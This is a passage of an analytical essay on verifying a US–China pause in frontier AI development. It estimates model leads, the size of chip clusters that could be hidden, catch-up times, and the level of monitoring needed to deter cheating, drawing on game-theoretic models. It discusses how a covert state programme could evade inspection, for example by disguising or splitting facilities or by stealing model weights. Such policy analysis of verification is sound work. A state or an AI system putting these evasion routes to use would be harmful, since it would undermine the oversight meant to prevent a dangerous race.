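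More careful measurement would help only up to a point. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154.0 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI judged the most capable Chinese model when it came out that month, scored 145.1. The gap equals nearly eight months of progress at 14 points a year. But Epoch's confidence intervals extend down to 151.5 for Gemini and up to 147.0 for Kimi, and those scores would make the gap less than four months. Both errors are unlikely to be that large at once. If they are independent, a more reasonable low estimate is about five months, which leaves a tolerance of three months. This estimate accounts only for statistical error in the scores, not for anything the developers had not released.

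The low end of the range in *Red Lines* therefore gives a tolerance of one month, compared with ten months on Trump's figures. An agreement that would need only light inspection if Trump's estimate is right would need very strict inspection if the low estimate in *Red Lines* is right.

### When the estimate changes

The lead can also appear to change quickly. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about equal to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. By 15 June 2026, if no better Chinese model had appeared, the gap had grown to ten months. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was about equal to a model from December 2025, and the gap fell to six months. With a possible error of three months and a reserve of two, American tolerance for undetected cheating would have dropped overnight from five months to one.

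Z.ai must have had the model for some time before releasing it, so for weeks before the release, the true lead had probably been shorter than ten months. A government that signed an agreement on 15 June would have relied on a larger margin than it had, even though neither country would have broken any rule.

Estimates can also move in the other direction. The Korea Times reported that Artificial Analysis ranked the Chinese model Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the firm's index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware. The gap widened partly because American models had improved and partly because Artificial Analysis had changed its method, adding tests on which Chinese models did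 slightly worse.

Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models could now fall up to nine months behind because of tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation. It starts from Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September, so its figure partly mixes the lag of Chinese models with the lag of open-weight models.

Politicians already react to such changes. NDTV reported that after Kimi K3 appeared, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, argued that the United States should not slow AI development with excessive regulation. A similar surprise could do more damage during an agreement. If a Chinese company suddenly released a model four months better than expected, American officials could not tell from the model's scores whether the company had cheated or had been closer all along.

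## How large a hidden AI programme could be

To apply the inequality, the leader needs an upper limit on G, the rival's largest possible secret gain. Without one, the leader could never say that its margin exceeded what its rival might be hiding, however long its lead. Chips are the obvious basis for such a limit, because a secret programme can do only as much computing as its chips allow.

### What size of facility could stay hidden

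Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that an undisguised data centre stays mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A facility of that size draws about 10 megawatts. For comparison, xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed about 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

A cheating state would presumably disguise the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could then confidently rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. If it used as much power per chip as Colossus did, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about a third as much electricity.

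Both figures are rough. The threshold of 10,000 is based on one open study, in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may well do better, and they describe what a state could achieve through active concealment as very uncertain.

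There are also many more small data centres than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100-equivalents. Inspectors could plausibly visit a thousand sites, but visiting 30,000 would be much harder, and a secret site might not be on any list of data centres.

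Limiting the size of each facility does not limit the size of the whole programme. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100-equivalents each would hold 100,000 in total, and each site would be too small for satellites to find reliably. But the sites would have to train a model together, and the largest successful decentralised training run so far was only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of the leading models, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. More sites would also give inspectors more chances to find one, as with Wiesner's hidden missiles.

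### Chips without a known owner

Investigators can also start from the number of chips that factories have made and subtract those they can trace. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with data from Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

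That limit is ten times the size of the largest facility they think a state might conceal, so it would do little to reassure a cautious government. The limit also depends on the total being right. Most chip companies do not publish exact sales, and Epoch AI says its estimates often carry significant uncertainty. An error of 1 per cent in the total would amount to about 200,000 chips.

Someone may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch had located facilities holding only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, though it looked only for large sites and used public sources. A known owner might also cooperate with a government that wanted to cheat. American companies own far more chips than Chinese ones, so a Chinese official worried about American cheating would have to consider chips with known owners as well as those without.

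A cheater's hidden stock of chips should not grow much after an agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten think that states could reliably track new chips, and that no country could currently build a secret factory for the most advanced ones. If they are right, a cheater would have to rely mainly on chips it had hidden at the start. Wiesner's worry about old stocks of nuclear material would then apply to chips, and the first count of chips would matter more than any later inspection.

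### What a hidden cluster could compute

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, but in a training run it spends much of its time waiting for data. Suppose it achieves 40 per cent of its maximum speed. In a year, which has about 31.5 million seconds, 100,000 such chips could perform

**100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31,500,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ calculations**

This is about two and a half times Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. A secret programme would probably need some of its compute for experiments, but even if they took half, the rest would be enough for a training run slightly larger than Grok 4's.

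Such a cluster would also break any of the caps that researchers have proposed. The strictest, 10²⁴ calculations per training run, is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants to halt the development of AI that far surpasses humans until someone can show how to build it safely. Of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one sets the limit at 10²⁵ and two set it at 10²⁷. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach each limit at 40 per cent of maximum speed.

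| Total calculations | With 10,000 H100-equivalents | With 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (cap in MIRI's draft) | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ (cap in one other proposal) | 29 days | 3 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (estimate for Grok 4) | 4 years | 5 months |
| 10²⁷ (cap in two other proposals) | 8 years | 10 months |

Even 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach MIRI's cap in about a month. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers of verification to oversee thousands of chips running for several months, so they were not trying to catch a violation this small.

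A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would be only about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million that Epoch counted, if we simplify by treating every chip as equal to an H100. A leader with 10 million H100-equivalents could in principle do a year of the hidden cluster's work in less than four days. A state with 500,000 would need 73 days. The hidden cluster could therefore be more than a thousand times larger than MIRI's cap and still be small compared with the leader's compute, but a state with less compute would have more reason to worry about it.

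The argument that a lead lets a state tolerate more cheating applies only if the state's fear is of being overtaken. Scher and colleagues worry instead about what a dangerous model could do, and say the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the world's stock. A government that fears both would have to set its tolerance by the stricter test, the number of unmonitored chips, which does not depend on its lead.

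### From chips to a capable model

A hidden cluster is of little use without people who know how to train models. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to the research their treaty would restrict. A secret programme would have to recruit some of them, and other governments might notice if well-known researchers stopped publishing or changed jobs. A larger team would make better use of the chips but would be harder to keep secret.

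Better algorithms can substitute for many chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. A programme with an improvement of that size could do as much with 100,000 chips as one without it could do with 720,000. The cheater could invent such an improvement, steal it, or read about it in a published paper.

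Training data would probably be less of an obstacle at first, because a state could copy what its companies had already collected. New data from users might be harder to get, since a secret programme could not release its models to the public.

The quickest way to get a capable model is to steal one. Anyone who copies a finished model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can skip the original training run. The thief needs only enough chips to run the model, plus some more to improve it. To account for this, MIRI's draft sets a lower cap of 10²³ calculations on further training of an existing model. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could do that many in about seven hours.

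Theft makes it much harder to put a limit on G. If the rival copied the leader's best model, it could erase an eight-month lead in a day with only a modest number of chips. It would still need its own research to get ahead, and it might not understand the model well enough to build the next one. But a leader that relies on having better models than its rival would already have lost its margin. Counting hidden chips therefore puts a limit on G only if the leader also keeps its model weights secure.

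The cheater could download one of the best open-weight models, which are only a few months behind the closed ones, and continue training it, so it may not need to steal a model. An open-weight model would give it less of a head start than a stolen one, but downloading it is free and carries no risk of exposure.

### The growing value of a fixed stock

Better algorithms would also make a fixed hidden cluster more useful every year. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that takes 100,000 chips a year to train today could be trained in the same time with about 33,000 chips one year from now, 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three.

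The required facility would therefore shrink from 100,000 H100-equivalents, the top of the range a state might conceal, to below 10,000 in a little over two years. Outsiders might then miss it even if nobody had disguised it. If the cheater instead kept all 100,000 chips, after three years it could train a model that would have needed 2.7 million chips at the start.

An agreement that slowed research would also slow the fall in the compute needed. If that compute fell by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of three, the same tenfold reduction would take nearly six years. But some advances are sudden. On the estimate Scher and colleagues use, the transformer alone equalled about two years of ordinary progress, so another discovery of that size could make an agreement unsafe with little warning.

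A hidden stock of chips would become a smaller share of the world's total if production continued. Total AI computing capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents would fall from 0.5 per cent of the total to about 0.15 per cent after one year. The cluster would still become able to train more dangerous models, so a state that tracked only its share would wrongly conclude that the problem was shrinking.

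### How much leakage the main proposals accept

In *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Under this proposal, which the group calls Plan A, both countries would locate existing chips, move them to data centres that the other side can inspect, and jointly control the supply of new ones.

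Plan A assumes that some chips would not be found. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, reports that the group thinks a rival using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The size of a hidden programme depends heavily on whose chips the percentage refers to. Alexander applies it first to existing chips in general and then to China's chips. If 1.5 per cent of all 20.2 million chips were missing and a single rival had them, it would have about 300,000. Running them at 40 per cent of maximum speed for a year, it could perform about eight times as many calculations as Epoch estimates for Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China has a much smaller stock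 of around two million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips. A cluster with 1.5 per cent of those, or 30,000, would need about 16 months to match the Grok 4 estimate.

In the scenario, the countries reach their agreement in the late 2020s, by which time the world's capacity may have grown substantially. If it kept growing by 3.3 times a year, it would be about 11 times larger after two years, and 1.5 per cent of it would be more than three million H100-equivalents.

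The public evidence is also far from enough to locate 98.5 per cent of the chips. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch could not trace to a particular company, governments would have to find all but about 300,000. They would have advantages that Epoch lacked, such as customer records from chip companies and the power to demand declarations. But no government has tried to find every AI chip in its own country, let alone in a rival's, so there is no track record to check the estimate against.

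MIRI's draft would prohibit groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so anyone could keep up to 16 without inspection. At 40 per cent of maximum speed, 16 H100-equivalents would take about 18 days to perform 10²² calculations, the threshold above which a training run requires approval and monitoring, and about five years to perform 10²⁴, the threshold above which training is banned. But if algorithms continued to improve threefold a year, after three years the same chips could train in a little over two months a model that would take them five years today. This is one reason the draft restricts research as well as chips.

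Larger secret programmes would break the treaty, and Scher and colleagues do not promise that inspectors would find them. They say that covert state-backed projects could make the agreement fail, and that it is hard to predict how well their safeguards would work. They add that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

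Critics of Plan A question whether missing chips are the right measure. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that rules on giant clusters might not be enough because researchers could discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. Plan A tries to make most progress come from larger computers rather than better algorithms, but it also requires AI research to be public, so people in a secret programme could read about any breakthrough. Another commenter replied that secrecy also had a problem, because the American and Chinese governments could probably run covert projects with more compute and knowledge than outsiders, and if both learned of a very efficient algorithm, either could secretly use it.

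The 98.5 per cent figure thus also depends on the assumption that, for many years, a small share of today's chips will not be enough to build a decisive AI. If that is wrong, inspectors could find as many chips as planned and still miss enough to build one.

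## How fast a secret programme could catch up

A rival with hidden chips would still need time to turn them into better models. The argument that a lead lets a state tolerate more undetected cheating depends on the leader being able to discover the programme and respond within that time. To test this, a government needs to estimate catch-up time, the number of months a follower would take to reach the leader's current level if the leader made no further progress.

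*Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 working paper by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, builds a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, a leader and a follower agree to pause the development of stronger AI, and either may secretly continue. The inputs are illustrative. Gan says that they describe a scenario and are not estimates of what any country can do, so the formulas deserve more weight than the numerical results.

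The scenario starts at a future point when AI can do all the work of software engineers and is speeding up AI research. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, even during a pause.

### How the gap closes

The follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, which the formula calls *a*. It also benefits from diffusion, meaning progress that comes from the leader's knowledge through publication, copying, hiring or theft. Diffusion closes a share *d* of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts, then

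**gap closed per month = a + d × remaining gap**

A follower that is far behind has a lot to copy, so diffusion is fast at first. As the follower gets closer, there is less left to copy, and eventually only its own research moves it forward.

To find the catch-up time, add a/d to the gap. The sum shrinks at the constant rate d, like a radioactive substance. It starts at the initial gap plus a/d, and the follower has caught up when only a/d is left. The sum has then fallen by a factor of 1 + u, where u is d × initial gap ÷ a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts. Something that shrinks at rate d takes ln(1 + u)/d months to fall by that factor, so

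**catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / d**

If u = 3.9 and d = 0.133, the catch-up time is ln(4.9) / 0.133, or about 12 months.

The lead is only half as long. If the follower's own research adds one unit of capability a month, diffusion initially adds another 3.9, for a total of 4.9 units a month. The gap is 3.9 ÷ 0.133, or 29.3 units. If both countries were gaining 4.9 units a month before the halt, the follower was six months behind. The table shows how the follower then slows down.

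| Months after the halt | Gap left (units) | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.3 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 9.1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The follower closes about 69 per cent of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

The formula also implies that each extra month of lead adds less time than the one before, because a follower that is further behind has more to copy. With the same a and d, a 3-month lead would last about 8 months and a 12-month lead about 16, so four times the lead would give the leader only twice as long to respond.

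### Where the twelve months come from

Gan assumed the 12-month catch-up time as an input, so the model's results are not evidence for it. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation published in August 2026. The group judged that the United States led China by about four to eight months, and that China would take roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. It spent "the better part of a week" on the proposals and did not present either figure as a measurement.

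Gan works backwards from these judgements to find how much of the follower's progress must come from copying (diffusion). With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, the share is about 80 per cent. It would be 94 per cent if the lead were four months and 58 per cent if it were eight.

Nobody has measured how much copying contributes to the follower's progress, and American agencies and Chinese laboratories disagree about it. If diffusion supplied only half of that progress, a six-month lead would take 8.3 months to close under the same formula. If it supplied none, and the follower kept up its previous pace, closing the lead would take six months. An American government that wrongly dismissed Chinese research as mostly imitation would therefore overestimate how long it had to respond.

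The AI Futures Project's year-long estimate was also for a slightly different scenario, in which the US halted and China openly carried on. Gan applies it to a secret programme during a mutual pause, and assumes that this programme runs as fast as the follower's normal one. A government that had let inspectors into its declared data centres could hardly hide its whole national programme, so a secret one would probably have much less compute.

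In the model, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of compute, so a programme with 1 per cent of the follower's usual compute would do its own research a tenth as fast. In the worked example, u would rise from 3.9 to 39 and the catch-up time would rise to 28 months. This effect is surprisingly small for a 99 per cent cut in compute, and the programme would still close more than 80 per cent of the gap in its first year.

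In the model, a small programme catches up in 28 months because diffusion needs no compute. That assumption is hard to believe, since a developer that copies an algorithm still has to train an AI model with it, and distilling a rival's model also takes chips. A small programme would probably take much longer. That would fit better with the estimate of more than a decade in *Introducing Plan A*, though that estimate is for gaining a decisive advantage, which is harder than catching up.

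Stealing a finished model's weights would be much faster, but a smooth formula cannot represent such a sudden jump.

### How soon the leader must respond

If the follower cheats, the leader stays paused until it has discovered the programme and restarted its own. It will still be ahead when it restarts if

**detection delay + response delay < catch-up time**

(If the agreement is due to end sooner than that, the leader restarts on schedule, and only the time until then counts.)

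For example, inspectors might find the programme after eight months, and the leader might need two more to restart. That total of ten months is less than twelve, so the leader passes. But by then the gap in the worked example has fallen from 29.3 units to 2.2, about two weeks of progress at the old pace. In Gan's scenario the leader could probably keep this small lead, because the follower's own research runs at only about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability.

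A leader that wants to stay two months ahead, as in the earlier examples, has to act much sooner. With a six-month lead it can lose four months, and the secret programme would close that much of the gap in less than six months. If the leader had overestimated its lead by three months and was really only three months ahead, it would fall below its two-month reserve in less than two months. The catch-up time in that case would still be about eight months, so a government that looked only at catch-up time would badly overestimate its safety.

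The response delay has received much less attention than detection. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, end their analysis when someone detects a violation, and leave open what response would follow or what would deter a violation. To respond, a government would have to check that the evidence was sound, decide to abandon the agreement, bring its researchers back together and free up enough chips. It might also want to confront the rival first, which would give the secret programme more time.

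*AI breakout time*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, suggests that slow-moving institutions need at least a year to react. If so, a 12-month catch-up time would leave no time for detection.

The post proposes an agreement that limits AI so that everyone stays at least two to three years away from dangerous capabilities, which the author defines as AI that can improve itself without human help or can help people carry out biological attacks. Its model is the former nuclear deal with Iran, which was meant to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The extra time allows for error, since the author would rather plan for three years and get one than plan for one year and get four months. Developers might have to destroy the weights of some of the best existing models, because a rogue developer that starts from a better model needs less time to reach the forbidden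 level.

In that proposal, the available time ends when anyone reaches a dangerous capability, so a longer lead over the rival would not extend it. A longer lead might even shorten it, if the leader stayed ahead by keeping models that a thief could use as a starting point.

### When cheating would not pay

Even if the follower could catch up before the leader responded, it might decide that cheating is not worth the risk. Gan studies this with a game in which two governments decide whether to sign an agreement and how much to spend on monitoring. Each then chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. If inspectors catch one cheating in time, the other ends its pause and the open race resumes.

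Each government gets one of four payoffs:

| Outcome for a government | Payoff | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats and the other does not find out in time | 3.2 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 |
| Both pause | 2.5 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 |
| It pauses while the other cheats successfully | 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

The first number in each calculation is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, which falls as more countries advance. The second is the value of the outcome to the government if there is no catastrophe. Survival is worth 1, and strategic control over AI is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one of them cheats successfully. The last number is what the government loses by developing AI or pausing.

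Without monitoring, the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing whatever the other does, since it gets 3.2 rather than 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

Monitoring makes cheating risky. A state that complies gets 2.5. If it cheats successfully it gets 3.2, a gain of 0.7, but if inspectors find out in time it gets 1.0, a loss of 1.5. Because the possible loss is about twice the possible gain, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection (0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5)) is enough to make cheating no better than complying.

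How much monitoring this takes depends on the response window. The main example has no response delay, so the window is the full 12 months of catch-up time. Gan treats discoveries as random events that happen at an average rate of m per month while a secret programme is running. The chance of no discovery in a window of w months is e^(−mw). To deter cheating this must be at most 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or 68 per cent, so m × w must be at least ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), which is 0.383. Gan calls this number the breakout temptation. The result is

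**minimum monitoring rate = temptation / response window = 0.383 / 12 ≈ 0.032 discoveries a month**

At this rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, but they would have a 32 per cent chance of finding it within the 12-month window.

Each government gains at most 1.5 by signing rather than racing openly. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each side 27 times the monthly rate, so neither would pay for a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.0556. Deterrence requires this maximum rate when the window is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months, which is the critical window. If a country had less time than that to respond, enough monitoring to deter its rival would cost more than the agreement was worth.

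The 12-month window passes this test at the start of the pause, and would still pass if the leader needed up to five months to restart, but it shrinks later as compute grows. If monitoring cost twice as much, the critical window would be 13.8 months and the agreement would fail from the first day. If it cost half as much, a window of about three and a half months would be enough.

Deterrence also requires a believable threat to restart. In the main example, the leader would restart after discovering a breach, because its payoff is 1.0 from an open race and only 0.6 from waiting. These payoffs assume a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, but the technical part of Gan's model uses 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than join the race. The follower could predict this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. In the model, safety research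 during the pause makes racing less dangerous, so the threat becomes believable after about six months.

A government that thinks AI is extremely dangerous thus has a strong reason to want an agreement, but its threat to restart is a weak way to enforce one. The model does not include other threats, such as economic sanctions, that might work better.

### Deterrence without protection

A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive to a rival with exactly these payoffs, but it does little to protect the leader if the rival cheats anyway, because a secret programme would still succeed 68 per cent of the time.

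A rival might cheat anyway because the leader has misjudged what the rival wants. Gan says that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. If the rival valued control of AI at 6 instead of 4, it would gain 1.4 from successful cheating and lose 1.8 if inspectors found out in time. Deterring it would then take a 44 per cent chance of timely detection. Inspections with a 32 per cent chance of timely detection would not deter this rival, and would probably not catch it in time either.

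The follower might also underestimate the chance of detection, or a faction in its government might start a programme without weighing the national interest.

A government that wanted protection could set the highest chance of successful cheating it would accept, then pay for enough monitoring to stay within that limit. For a limit of 10 per cent, monitoring would have to produce ln(10) ÷ 12, or 0.19, discoveries a month, which is six times the rate needed for deterrence. This would cost each side 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

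Even if both governments spent their whole gain from the agreement on monitoring, a cheater would still succeed about 51 per cent of the time. Cutting this to 10 per cent at a price they would accept would require monitoring to become about 70 per cent cheaper, or the window to grow to more than three years. On these figures, the two countries could afford enough monitoring to deter each other from cheating, but not enough to protect themselves if one cheated anyway.

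The tolerance argument therefore still matters in a model about deterrence. A leader that could survive a successful breach might accept a 68 per cent chance of missing one, as long as it thought a breach was unlikely. If a leader could not survive a breach, its safety under the agreement would depend on whether it had judged the rival's motives correctly.

More monitoring could also produce more false alarms, which the model leaves out. Every discovery in the model is true and public, so an innocent country never triggers a response. Real inspectors would sometimes be wrong, and if the leader restarted its programme after a false alarm, it would cause the race that both sides had made sacrifices to avoid.

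### A rival with similar compute

The main example assumes a follower that does little research of its own. Gan also considers followers that are also six months behind but copy less and do more of their own research. The table gives their catch-up times at the start of a pause and the monitoring needed to deter them. Neither side will pay for monitoring above 0.056 discoveries a month.

| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Speed of its own research (leader = 1) | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (discoveries a month) |
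|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | 0.042 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 0.050 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 | 0.064 |
| None | 1.00 (equal compute) | 4.4 | 0.087 |

A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. This is less than its six-month lag because compute has grown since the leader made the same progress. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Neither side would pay for that much at the baseline cost, so no agreement is possible. An agreement would become possible at the start of a pause if monitoring cost half as much.

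All five followers are six months behind, but the time the leader has to respond ranges from 4.4 to 12 months. To work out how much time it has, a leader therefore needs to know why the follower is keeping up, as well as the size of the gap between their models, which agencies like CAISI measure.

A longer lead can make up for a smaller advantage in compute. Gan calculates that if the follower copies nothing, the leader can have the critical 6.89 months only if it is at least 11.6 months ahead of a follower with equal compute, 7.3 months ahead of one with half the leader's compute, or 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter. The same formula gives about three months for a follower with a tenth.

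If the follower had half of America's compute, the eight-month lead that CAISI estimated in April would be long enough, but the six-month lead it estimated in June would not. Either lead would be long enough against a follower with a tenth of America's compute, so the United States would be safer if its advantage in infrastructure really is at least tenfold. These figures assume no diffusion. A follower that also copied from the leader would catch up sooner with the same compute, so the leader would need a longer lead.

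### A rival with equally good models

If the two countries have equally good models when they pause, any secret progress puts the cheater in front. The catch-up time is zero, so inspectors can never find a programme before it takes the lead, and no amount of monitoring can deter it. This is consistent with the simple argument that a near-peer has no margin and so can tolerate no cheating.

The result changes if a small lead does not matter. Gan therefore asks how many months of full-speed progress ahead a cheater would have to be for its lead to be decisive. If the threshold is six months, the other country has six months to respond at the start of the pause, which is shorter than the critical window, so the agreement fails. If the threshold is nine or twelve months, the other country has enough time. Two equal countries that could each survive being up to a year behind would have as long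 to respond as the leader in the main example.

A near-peer might then tolerate a fair amount of cheating. The claim that it could tolerate only a little assumes that being even slightly behind is intolerable. As in the debate over the hydrogen bomb, measuring the two countries' progress more accurately would not settle whether that is true.

A lead helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. Suppose that the countries have equal compute and that a lead of 12 months is decisive. A cheater that starts level needs 12 months to get that far ahead. Gan's formulas together imply that a cheater that starts six months behind needs about 14.4 months, so a six-month lead gives the other country only about ten more weeks. The other country would gain much more time if the decisive lead turned out to be 18 months rather than 12.

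The agreement has to give each country enough time to respond if the other cheats. Gan assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats, which may be an overestimate. If a 12-month lead is decisive and the leader is already six months ahead, it needs to make only six more months of progress in secret. The follower would then have less than the critical 6.89 months to respond, and would have good reason to refuse the agreement.

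### When being overtaken would matter

The main example assumes that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower passes it, but Gan points out that this need not be true, even in the model. Suppose that the agreed pause lasts 36 months, that the follower cheats from the first day, and that the leader notices nothing until the pause ends. The follower catches up after 12 months and stays ahead for the next two years. Yet the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, less than four months after it resumes work.

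The follower loses its advantage once it is in front, because it has nobody left to copy. It then has to rely on its own research, which is only about 13 per cent as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. Meanwhile, the leader's stock of chips has kept growing, so the leader can advance very quickly when it restarts.

If all that matters is who gets there first, the leader in this example could tolerate three years of undetected cheating, far more than its six-month lead would suggest. If even a temporary advantage for the follower is dangerous, perhaps because it could use its better models for cyberattacks, the leader could tolerate at most 12 months, or about six if it wants to keep a two-month reserve. The inequality can represent both views, because a government prepared to fall behind for a while could set its reserve R below zero, which would raise its tolerance.

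The three-year result depends on the leader having far more compute than its rival. A follower with equal compute would not slow down after taking the lead. By the same formulas, even if it started six months behind, it would reach the final milestone after about 20 months, with 16 months left in the leader's pause.

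## How growth changes tolerance over time

The 12-month catch-up time in Gan's main example applies only to a follower that starts cheating on the first day of the pause. A follower that waited a year would need 8.6 months, and one that waited two years would need 5.7. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but the agreement lets both keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later can do its research faster. A margin that is safe when governments sign may be unsafe two years later, much as the American lead in warheads shrank after SALT I.

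### Chips that accumulate during a pause

If compute doubles every six months and research speed grows with the square root of compute, the follower could do its own research twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. Diffusion does not speed up, because it depends on the size of the gap, which does not change, so catch-up time falls by less than a third in the first year.

The effect is stronger between two countries with equal models and equal compute, where a cheater has nothing to copy. If a lead of 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive and the cheater starts d months into the pause, Gan's formula simplifies to

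**response window = 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12))**

The other country has 12 months to respond at the start, 7.0 after one year, 3.9 after two and 2.0 after three.

A shorter window requires more monitoring to deter cheating. The table gives the figures for the main example, in which an open race is worth 1.0 to each country.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (discoveries a month) | Payoff from the agreement, after monitoring costs |
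|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation becomes unsustainable at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to the critical window of 6.89 months and the burden of deterrence begins to outweigh the agreement's benefits.

Tests like CAISI's would not detect this, because they compare models and the models have not changed. A government would have to track its rival's chips to notice that it had less time to respond.

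### What moves the date

The table gives the last month in which cooperation can be sustained during a 36-month pause. That date depends heavily on what monitoring costs and how quickly the leader can restart.

| Cost of monitoring | Restart takes no time | Restart takes one month | Restart takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
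| Double the baseline | Never | Never | Never |

At the baseline cost, each month of restart delay shortens the agreement by about four months, because catch-up time falls by only about a quarter of a month for every month of the pause. A government that kept its research team together and its chips ready could therefore make an agreement last considerably longer. (At half the cost with no delay, the agreement in effect lasts to the end. After month 31.8, the scheduled restart comes before the follower could catch up.)

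Faster growth in compute has a similar effect. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the last supportable month would be 10.9, the same as with a two-month restart delay.

The agreement would also end sooner if the rival copied less. If diffusion supplied 41 per cent of the follower's initial progress rather than 81 per cent, the agreement would last only until month 2.5. Between two equal countries for which a 12-month lead is decisive, it would last until month 12.4.

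Gan gives the follower 12 months to respond to cheating by the leader. If growing compute also shortens that time, and a 12-month advance by the leader is decisive, the date again falls to month 12.4. The follower would then run short of time to respond before the leader did, and that would end the agreement.

How long cooperation lasts also depends on how dangerous the two governments think AI is. If the risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent, the leader's threat to restart is not believable at first, and cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If Gan instead sets the risk in a race at 28 per cent, the threat is believable from the start, but avoiding a race is worth less, and cooperation fails almost immediately. The figure of 18.9 months comes from a third set of risks, chosen for the game, so it is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

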